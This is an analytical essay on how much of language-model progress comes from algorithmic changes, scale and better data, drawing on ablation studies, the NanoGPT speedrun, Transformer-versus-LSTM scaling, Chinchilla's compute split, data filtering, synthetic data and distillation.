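Here the combined gain is only slightly less than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying the first three rows gives 3.65 at the smaller size and 1.92 at the larger, compared with the measured 3.48 and 1.80. This fits the explanation above, since a component added to a basic model has few others to depend on.

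FlashAttention reorganizes the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, to suit the chip's memory. This doesn't change the result, so the true gain in arithmetic should be a factor of exactly 1, and the measured 1.06 gives some idea of the noise. FlashAttention did cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

The combined gain of the first three components roughly halved as the model doubled in size, although two sizes this close together can't establish a trend. The last two components were multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored values across parallel parts of the calculation, and sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. They may have done better than that, because both larger models finished with a lower loss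 than the basic model, which by the study's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. A researcher who tested only the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected multi-query attention, which Google's much larger PaLM uses.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented series of tweaks comes from a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). They can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of training text, so the contest excludes progress in data. They must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target, at a significance level of 1%. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's May 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes.

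The NanoGPT speedrun record fell to 25 minutes in October 2024, 5 minutes in November and 3 minutes in January 2025. It stayed near 3 minutes until July and then dropped another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it was about 86 seconds, 31 times faster than at the start, and in June it reached 77 seconds (Wang, 2026).

In April, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a speedup of about 21 times, and deeper ones only about 1.5 times. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a speedup of 6.7 times, adaptations 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times. The categories are a matter of judgment. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% by switching to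 a new software library, FlexAttention, which was easy for the contestant to adopt but had been hard to write.

So most of the improvement came from small ideas, which still added up to a large gain. Original ideas also became more common. Only one of the first 20 records relied on one, compared with a third of the later records, including record 58, which used a new form of attention.

### Whether the records are getting smaller

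Successive records brought smaller gains, but most of that decline came in a single drop. Between the first record and the 19th, in January 2025, the time fell from 45 minutes to 3.14, or about 14% per record. A July analysis by METR (2026) reports that the time fell another 57% by the 82nd record, in April 2026, or about 1.3% per record, with no single contribution worth more than 8%.

Within this later period, METR found that the average percentage gain held steady. The human effort behind each 1% gain also seemed steady, at around 16 hours, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. METR was surprised by the stability and doubts that it would last over a wider range.

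The drop around record 19 probably happened because contestants had used up the published ideas, rather than because they had run out of possible improvements. They had started from a recipe close to 2019's, so they could apply years of other people's research. METR estimates that an original change takes about eight times as much effort as a copied one for each 1% improvement.

A less encouraging statistical analysis, in a comment under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts the main break at record 12 and finds that the time was then roughly proportional to the record number raised to the power −0.53. On that curve, record 20 would save about 2.6% and record 80 about 0.7%. The curve implies a total fall of 54% between records 19 and 82, close to the actual 57%, so we can't tell from the overall fall whether the gain per record held steady or slowly shrank.

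In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach converts the contest's gains into a yearly rate by spreading them over the seven years since GPT-2. With data held fixed, the arithmetic needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Adding a rough allowance for better data raises that factor to about 2.2, still below the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found for pretraining.

Gundlach and colleagues' ablation study implies almost the same rate, 1.58 times a year, for models of about this size between 2012 and 2023. The two agree less well over the years both cover, 2019 to 2023, when the ablations imply a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate gives 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks help only in the contest, but also that the ablation study missed some real improvements.

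### Fewer operations or better use of the chips

A training run can finish sooner because it needs fewer arithmetic operations or because the chips get through them faster. Only the reduction in operations is a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations behind each speedrun record and found that almost all the improvement came from needing fewer of them. Better use of the hardware made training only about 1.1 times faster. This is consistent with Jordan's figures for early 2025, when training was 15 times faster than Karpathy's baseline and used about 14 times fewer tokens.

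That baseline already used the chips well, however, so there was little left to gain. For the period before that baseline, Gundlach compares the $43,000 to $50,000 it cost to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 Karpathy paid to reproduce it in 2024. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 10, and fewer operations explain a factor of about 3. That leaves a factor of a little over 2 for better use of the chips, though errors in the inputs could make the true figure anything from negligible to large.

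Parker Whitfill's estimate implies much more. METR reports that Whitfill puts the total speedup on fixed hardware since 2019 at about 700 times, and the reduction in arithmetic at a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that reduction compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of roughly 20 from using the hardware more efficiently.

However large the past gain from using chips more fully was, further gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the share of peak speed that large training runs achieved: 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 55% for one system in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Much of the engineering work in this area goes into keeping the share from falling as clusters grow.

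### Muon and other optimizers

Muon, the optimizer behind the third speedrun record, is the contest's best-known invention. At each step of training, an optimizer calculates an update for each matrix of parameters. This update is itself a matrix and can be written as U·S·Vᵀ, where S holds the update's strength in each of several independent directions. Muon sets all these strengths to roughly 1 so that a few strong directions don't dominate. It does this with a short series of matrix multiplications, because calculating U, S and V exactly would be too slow.

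Jordan reports that the speedrun's small model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and that Muon adds less than 2% to training time. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were also trained with Muon, which is good evidence that it works at scale but doesn't show how much compute it saves there.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters with AdamW and with SGD. AdamW's advantage stayed roughly constant across these sizes, so an optimizer's gain can carry over to a larger model, though even the largest model tested was tiny.

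### Ten times since 2018, or more

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes the strongest case that improvements to the core learning algorithm have been modest. Byrnes sets aside the Transformer itself and the later correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. Everything since 2018 then comes to perhaps 10 times, or about 30% a year. The estimate combines three rough guesses:

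- 3 times for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as gpt-oss-20b does
- at most 1.5 times for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested
- 2 times for everything they left out

Byrnes doesn't deny that technique in the broad sense has improved faster. He counts data, longer context and training for reasoning separately.

As a check, Byrnes uses Karpathy's figure, quoted in Willison (2026), that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but so do many other combinations.

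Dario Amodei described a faster pace in a 2025 essay, writing that leading companies regularly find changes that multiply the value of their compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. Byrnes calculates that this would amount to at least 3,000 times over seven years and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and they drop from 60% to 40% of their peak speed because they spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers bring them back to 60%, the company may record a gain of 1.5 times from technique, although the extra chips already count as scale. However, a commenter pointed out that Amodei gave his overall guess of 4 times a year as the current rate, so he may not believe the seven-year gain was as high as 3,000 times.

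Another commenter objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six changes when the field has produced more than 40. The commenter lists recent ones from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including models with hundreds of small experts, compressed attention, training to predict several tokens at once, and a version of Muon that the commenter estimates is worth about a factor of 2. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the study stops in mid-2023 and that the team considers several of these changes important. The ablations therefore can't show that progress in technique has slowed since then.

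A list of techniques doesn't show how much they add up to, though. Compressed attention mainly saves memory, and some others let a model handle more text. The total also depends heavily on how the gains combine. Forty changes that each gave a 10% gain would multiply to a 45-fold gain. If they kept the same share of their predicted gain as Gundlach and colleagues' four components, the real total would be between 2.4-fold and 20-fold.

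The commenter's direct example of a tenfold gain is the difference in compute that three families of models needed for the same score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test mentioned earlier. But the most efficient family, DeepMind's Gopher, dates from 2021, and the other two, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, date from 2023, so the difference is between developers, not progress over time. Byrnes replies that data may explain it, since Gopher's training collection held about 20 times as much text from books. The example therefore doesn't show that architecture or the optimizer caused the difference.

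The speedrun is a better challenge to Byrnes's figure. Contestants cut the arithmetic needed to reach a fixed loss nearly 30-fold without better data or mixture-of-experts. Some of that surely comes from tricks that work only in the contest. Even so, Byrnes's estimate of about 3-fold for everything apart from mixture-of-experts looks too low for models of this size.

### What small models can show about large ones

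Commercial models use far more training compute than the speedruns and ablations. An early-2025 speedrun record took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the ablations took around 10¹⁵. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 200 million times as much as the speedrun.

Most of the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models, over the range that anyone has checked. Gundlach finds similar gains in the contest's second track, for models of about 350 million parameters. Jordan also scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. At 124 million parameters, that month's records were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. The two comparisons use different measures, but they suggest that a model 12 times larger kept most, though not all, of the benefit. Jordan agrees that some methods are unlikely to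 work at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the size of its raw output scores.

Small experiments can also miss techniques that help only in large models, and mixture-of-experts is the clearest case. Gundlach and colleagues considered it too difficult to test at their scale, and Sanderson and colleagues also left it out of their experiments. Both used published results instead and reached very different estimates. Gundlach and colleagues settled on a gain of at most a factor of 2, while Sanderson and colleagues chose a factor of 7 to 11. The upper figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that differ in many other ways. The estimates differ by a factor of about 5, more than the combined gain from the four components that Gundlach and colleagues reverted together.

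## Changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute

Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts may differ so widely because the gain depends on the size of the training run. Some techniques help more in large runs than in small ones, so a gain measured at one size doesn't carry over to another. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes how Sanderson's team sorted techniques on this basis. The team put the Transformer among the techniques that need large amounts of compute, estimated its gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and attributed perhaps 99% of the total gain from technique to this group. But they could train only small models, so the sorting depends heavily on published results. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain changes as compute grows.

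### Why the gain can depend on compute

Suppose an older method has a reducible loss of a·C^(−α) and a newer one has b·C^(−β), with the same irreducible loss. A model trained by the older method with compute C reaches some loss. The newer method reaches that loss with C/f, where f is the compute-equivalent gain, so

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

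If the two exponents are equal, the power of C disappears and the gain is the same at every amount of compute. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute for as long as both scaling laws hold.

A small difference in the exponents is enough. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain grows as the sixth root of compute, so every thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 3.2. Suppose the two methods happen to be equally good at 10¹⁵ FLOP:

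| Compute used by the older method (FLOP) | Gain from the newer method |
|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.32× |
| 10¹⁵ | 1× |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.2× |
| 10²¹ | 10× |
| 10²⁴ | 32× |

A researcher who tried the newer method at 10¹² FLOP would find it three times worse than the old one and might well drop it.

C in this formula is the older method's compute. Developers more often know a new model's compute and ask how much the old method would have needed to match it. In that case the exponent is β/α − 1, or 0.2 in this example, so a thousandfold rise in the new model's compute multiplies the gain by about 4.

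The benefit of a change can also shrink as compute grows. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, cites a study which found that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

### The Transformer against the LSTM

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. A Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on the same web text to see how their losses fell with compute:

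- LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters
- modern Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million
- older-style Transformers of the same sizes, with the four later components from the ablations reverted

With the learning rate tuned separately for each model family, the fitted scaling laws, which assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9, had exponents of 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the older Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. With those exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies a modern Transformer's compute-efficiency advantage over an LSTM by about 15, but its advantage over an older Transformer by only about 1.4.

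An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The researchers extrapolate a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared. The figure of 29 also seems to involve some extrapolation, because under the fitted law an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach 4.4, while the largest one in the experiment probably used about 10¹⁷.

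The researchers tried to give the LSTM a fair chance. They started from a strong recipe published in 2017 but removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because LSTMs did much better without it on this much text. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one.

### How to divide compute between parameters and text

The other large change was in how developers split compute between model size and training data, and it required no extra compute. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any extra compute go into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that parameters and tokens should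 grow at about the same rate. Their rule is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, but about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's. Later work traced Kaplan's mistake to the small size of the models, an incomplete parameter count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

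The penalty for following Kaplan's rule grows because the model is trained on too little text. In Chinchilla's scaling law, the part of the loss due to limited text is proportional to D^(−0.28), where D is the number of tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, D grows only as C^0.27, so that part shrinks as C^(−0.076). With the best split, the whole reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.154). From the formula for f(C), ten times the compute therefore multiplies the gain from Chinchilla's rule by about 3.2 in very large runs.

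In smaller runs the relationship is less simple. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain at any amount of compute, which gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

The two rules nearly agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so correcting Kaplan's would have brought little benefit until developers trained much larger models. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is partly why the correction took until 2022. Finding the error also required many large training runs, which were very expensive.

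This is a calculation, unlike the LSTM comparison. It assumes that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct and that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. OpenAI didn't follow it exactly for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, Kaplan's rule would have given roughly 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens. By Chinchilla's formula, GPT-3's split between parameters and tokens used about 3 times as much compute as necessary, compared with 11 times for Kaplan's.

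### What the changes add up to

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, a developer using an LSTM would have needed 3,360 times as much compute as one using all the techniques they counted. The Transformer and Chinchilla's rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 2.7 is the product of their estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts and the 1.33 they measured for the four later components together.

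Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930 in the first version of the study and in the abstract for a 2026 conference, then lowered it in a revision that November. On a logarithmic scale, the new total covers about 81% of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens) and many small innovations could account for the rest.

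An error in the Chinchilla calculation would barely affect the total. The researchers trained the LSTMs and the Transformers with the same ratio of text to parameters, then used the calculation to estimate how a Transformer would have performed under Kaplan's rule. If they overestimated the gain from Chinchilla's rule, they underestimated the gain from the Transformer by the same factor.

Mixture-of-experts could change the total much more. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain rises with compute. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about Gundlach and colleagues' work, explains how other studies could have missed this. A mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each parameter it uses, so comparing it with a dense model at the same ratio of text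 to parameters puts it at a disadvantage. The commenter reads one set of experiments as showing a 3-fold gain when a model uses an eighth of its network on each token, and a 6-fold gain when it uses a thirty-second.

If the gain in 2023 was 7 instead of 2, the total would rise to nearly 12,000. Changes that help more at larger scale would then account for about 97% of the logarithmic gain. However, some of the evidence for large gains comes from designs that developers adopted after 2023.

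### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that Transformers scale better than LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the study extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, from training runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to models trained with up to 10²³. The relationship between the gain and compute could change over that range.

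Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total gain is by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the fitted curves tied to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule accounted for most of it in every case. Changing the assumed irreducible loss affected the total much less.

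The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, but that doesn't account for the possibility that the researchers trained one family badly. Other groups have published similar exponents for Transformers, but there is little research on how to scale LSTMs, and it took the field years to learn how to scale Transformers well. With as much research, LSTMs might have a steeper scaling law and a smaller disadvantage. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which gave the Transformer little chance to benefit from using distant context.

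Agreement with the 22,000-fold estimate isn't strong support for the extrapolation either. Whitfill showed that the regression behind the estimate could be badly biased, and the regression assumes that a year of progress brings the same gain at every scale. Byrnes found it odd that the first version of the study explained nearly all of the estimated improvement while leaving out techniques for handling longer text, which should have contributed something. The revision's lower total leaves more of the improvement unexplained, and those techniques could account for some of it.

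The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A fixed set of techniques whose benefit grows with compute can't explain that improvement, but better data could. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about pretraining between 2012 and 2023 than about everything developers have done since.

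### The same history against different baselines

When gains depend on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is used as the baseline. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows tenfold in that time, a researcher who compares each year's best model with an LSTM will find that technique improved by about 39% a year, even though nobody invented anything after 2018.

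Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured growth in efficiency depends on the baseline, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so growth against that baseline is zero. A forecast that extends the 63% trend could therefore be exactly right even if AI models got no better than a present-day Transformer trained with the same compute.

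Testing whether technique has slowed down therefore requires a recent baseline. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies already compare each new model with methods from about a year earlier, in which case estimates of r, the returns to research effort, need only a small correction.

Dividing the credit between technique and scale raises a similar problem, because the split depends on which comes first. Suppose a technique multiplies effective compute by 4 at a developer's current budget and by 40 at a budget a thousand times larger. Adopting the technique and scaling up multiplies effective compute by 40,000 in either order. If the developer adopts the technique first, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 and then 10,000, and technique gets 13% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the developer scales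 up first, the factors are 1,000 and then 40, and technique gets 35%.

The disputed factor of 10 exists only because the developer both changed the technique and increased compute. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley values in the 2024 study do, would give technique 24%, but that is a convention for sharing the credit. A regression that uses time to measure technique can assign the whole joint gain to technique, because compute was rising in the same years. Gundlach and colleagues think this happened in earlier estimates, and that much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from the growth in compute.

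Separating the effects of technique and scale would require testing old and new techniques at several amounts of compute. A single ablation measures the gain at only one size, and the record of released models rarely shows how an old technique would have performed with the compute used for newer models.

### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

Forethought used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to ask how fast efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown:

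| | Gain, 2017–2025 | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rises as it did historically | 21,400× | about 7 months |
| Compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | about 13 months |

The second row would be different for a different fixed amount of compute. It also overstates recent progress, because almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, Chinchilla's rule gives almost no gain, so the other techniques Gundlach and colleagues counted combine to a gain of less than 3-fold. Over eight years, that is a doubling time of more than five years.

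But these figures estimate how much techniques developed while compute was growing rapidly would have helped without that growth. Researchers who expect compute budgets to grow have good reason to look for methods that suit large models and to drop ideas that help only small ones. If budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, researchers would probably have put more effort into methods that work well at that scale, and some of those methods might have succeeded.

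The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence that they would have. Even if part of its nearly 30-fold saving in arithmetic comes from tricks that work only in the contest, a saving of far more than 3-fold was probably possible at small scale.

Past progress may also be a poor guide to what happens if compute stops growing at a much higher level. Forethought describes two ways to reason about this. If most past gains needed growing compute, we should expect slower progress without it. But if each level of compute makes new kinds of technique worthwhile, there could be many more to find at 10³² FLOP than at 10²⁷, even if compute never grew beyond that. Commenters on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* disagree in a similar way. One thinks the results make rapid self-improvement by AI on fixed hardware unlikely. Another replies that if two changes produced 91% of past progress, nobody knows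 what a third would do. There are too few large changes on record to tell which view is right.

The question matters for proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and whose designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that rate depends on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer than they expect, and there would be less need to restrict research on algorithms. It would be harder to hold back technique while letting compute grow. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at current levels of compute that researchers would almost certainly notice.

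Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which used equal training compute, however, implied faster progress at fixed compute, with a gain of between 32 and about 3,100 times from 2020 to 2025. Both models are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs contributes nothing to that figure. The other changes in Gundlach and colleagues' list multiply to about 8 at most: 3 for a better split of compute between model size and data than GPT-3's, 2 for mixture-of-experts and 1.33 for the later components. Using 7 for mixture-of-experts would raise the total to 28, still just below Epoch's range. Epoch's comparison used a knowledge benchmark instead of loss, so it also includes any gains from better data and from training the newer model to reason.

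## Better data, synthetic data and distillation

Known changes to architecture explain too little of the gap between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, and better data is the obvious candidate for the rest. Across the field, forecasters usually credit "algorithms" with whatever progress compute doesn't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues for treating data as a separate cause and expects it to account for most of that progress.

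Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text, which counts as scale, but also on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. Spending on data has grown too. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently most of it from AI companies. Millidge admits to giving no detailed evidence in the essay.

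Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He finds that hard to believe of two models with such similar algorithms, and he too thinks better data explains much of the gain, along with changes that help more at larger scale. But he isn't sure this explanation fits the numbers, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

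### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Millidge proposed holding compute fixed and training old and new recipes on old and new data. A September 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports such an experiment. The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

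Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, gave 3.7. The two changes together gave about 15, far less than the 44 expected if their gains multiplied, so each change's share of the combined gain depends on which is made first. On a logarithmic scale, the data change accounts for 92% of the combined gain if it is made first and 52% if it is made second.

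That is good evidence for Millidge's claim about small models, but a factor of 15 in six years is far short of a million. It equals 1.57 times a year, about half the usual estimate for pretraining. The researchers point out that their runs were too small to benefit from some improvements, and that much research on models has made very large training runs possible by preventing instability and saving memory. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with English multiple-choice questions.

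### Filtering and mixing

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text, apply simple rules to remove pages that look like junk, delete duplicates and use a small classifier to pick the best of what remains. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran standard filters on a sample of Common Crawl. Keeping only English left 28% of the text, a fuller set of rules left 13%, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier left 2.1%.

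Mixing means choosing how much text to take from each source or topic. Developers can set the proportions by judgment, tune them in small training runs, or adjust them while the model trains.

Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests a filter called BETR, which selects text for its similarity to benchmark questions:

1. Convert the benchmarks' practice questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
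2. Score each document by how closely it matches any one question.
3. Train a small classifier to predict these scores, and use it to rank the whole collection.
4. Keep the top 10%.

The researchers trained more than 500 models with about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. BETR gave a gain of 4.7 over the starting collections, which already had some filtering. That gain ranged from 1.8 on a test of pronoun resolution to 10.4 on easy science questions. Over the best existing filters, the gain was 1.8 to 2.8.

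Part of this gain comes from fitting the data to the benchmarks being tested. On benchmarks that BETR had not targeted, the same models fell to third place, behind those trained with an existing filter. A version of BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks did better there, and still matched or beat the existing filters on the original ten. Broad targeting therefore seems to give a real but smaller gain.

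Filtering may matter less as compute grows. The Apple study found that keeping the top 3% of text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and it projects that the best share rises to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in its own experiments and suggests that the Apple result comes from extrapolation.

Mohri and colleagues go further and argue that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered text was worst for small models, but best for models with 330 million parameters or more after enough passes through it. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words had been shuffled. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, they project that unfiltered text will beat text selected by a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP.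 That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite, so filtering should remain useful for some years.

### Training repeatedly on limited text

Filtering also discards text, and the supply of text grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes falls quickly.

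Kim and colleagues studied how much a developer could improve a model with only 200 million tokens of training text but unlimited compute. With standard methods, extra passes over the text and extra parameters both eventually made the model worse, because it began to memorize the text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero during training. For their largest models, the best setting was 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss more than training one very large model did.

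Standard methods would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the result. That figure assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but a single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage. *q0* (2026) aims to avoid separate training runs by combining snapshots from a single run.

This is an unusual kind of progress in technique because it uses more compute to reduce the amount of text needed. A developer with plenty of good unused text would do better to train on that. But if compute continues to grow faster than the supply of text, methods like these will determine how much of the extra compute is useful.

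### Rephrased and invented text

Language models can also write training text. In rephrasing, the developer has a model rewrite a web page as, say, an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers, and mixes the result with ordinary text. Alternatively, the model can write new material, such as textbook chapters, from a list of topics.

Controlled studies support adding rephrased text to web text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse.

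DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports a similar figure in *BeyondWeb* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of the company's data matched the benchmark accuracy that the same model reached with 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, a speedup of 7.7 times. The company rephrased documents it had already selected for quality, so the figure includes a gain from filtering. The speedup was 2.7 times when compared with Nvidia's rephrased collection, a much stronger baseline.

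The gain is smaller when only real text is in short supply. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to the case of 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Using 32 rephrased versions of each document cut the real text needed by a factor of 1.48, and further versions seemed unlikely to help. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised that factor to 1.64. Splitting the original document into pieces and inserting a model's reasoning between them raised it to 1.80. The gains from these two methods showed less sign of levelling off.

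Rephrasing takes fairly little compute. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it, so a 3-billion-parameter model can generate a token with about an eighth of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on it. Reading the source page adds a similar amount. Larger models need more compute to generate text. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, and regards this as an extreme case.

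### Distillation and the compute nobody counts

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer runs a large model, the teacher, over some text and records the probability it gives to every possible next token. A smaller model, the student, then learns to reproduce those probabilities instead of only predicting the token that came next. The student learns more from each token this way, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens were plausible. A developer without access to the probabilities can train the student on text the teacher writes.

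Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher and then run it, so the apparent gain of more than 30 times is overstated.

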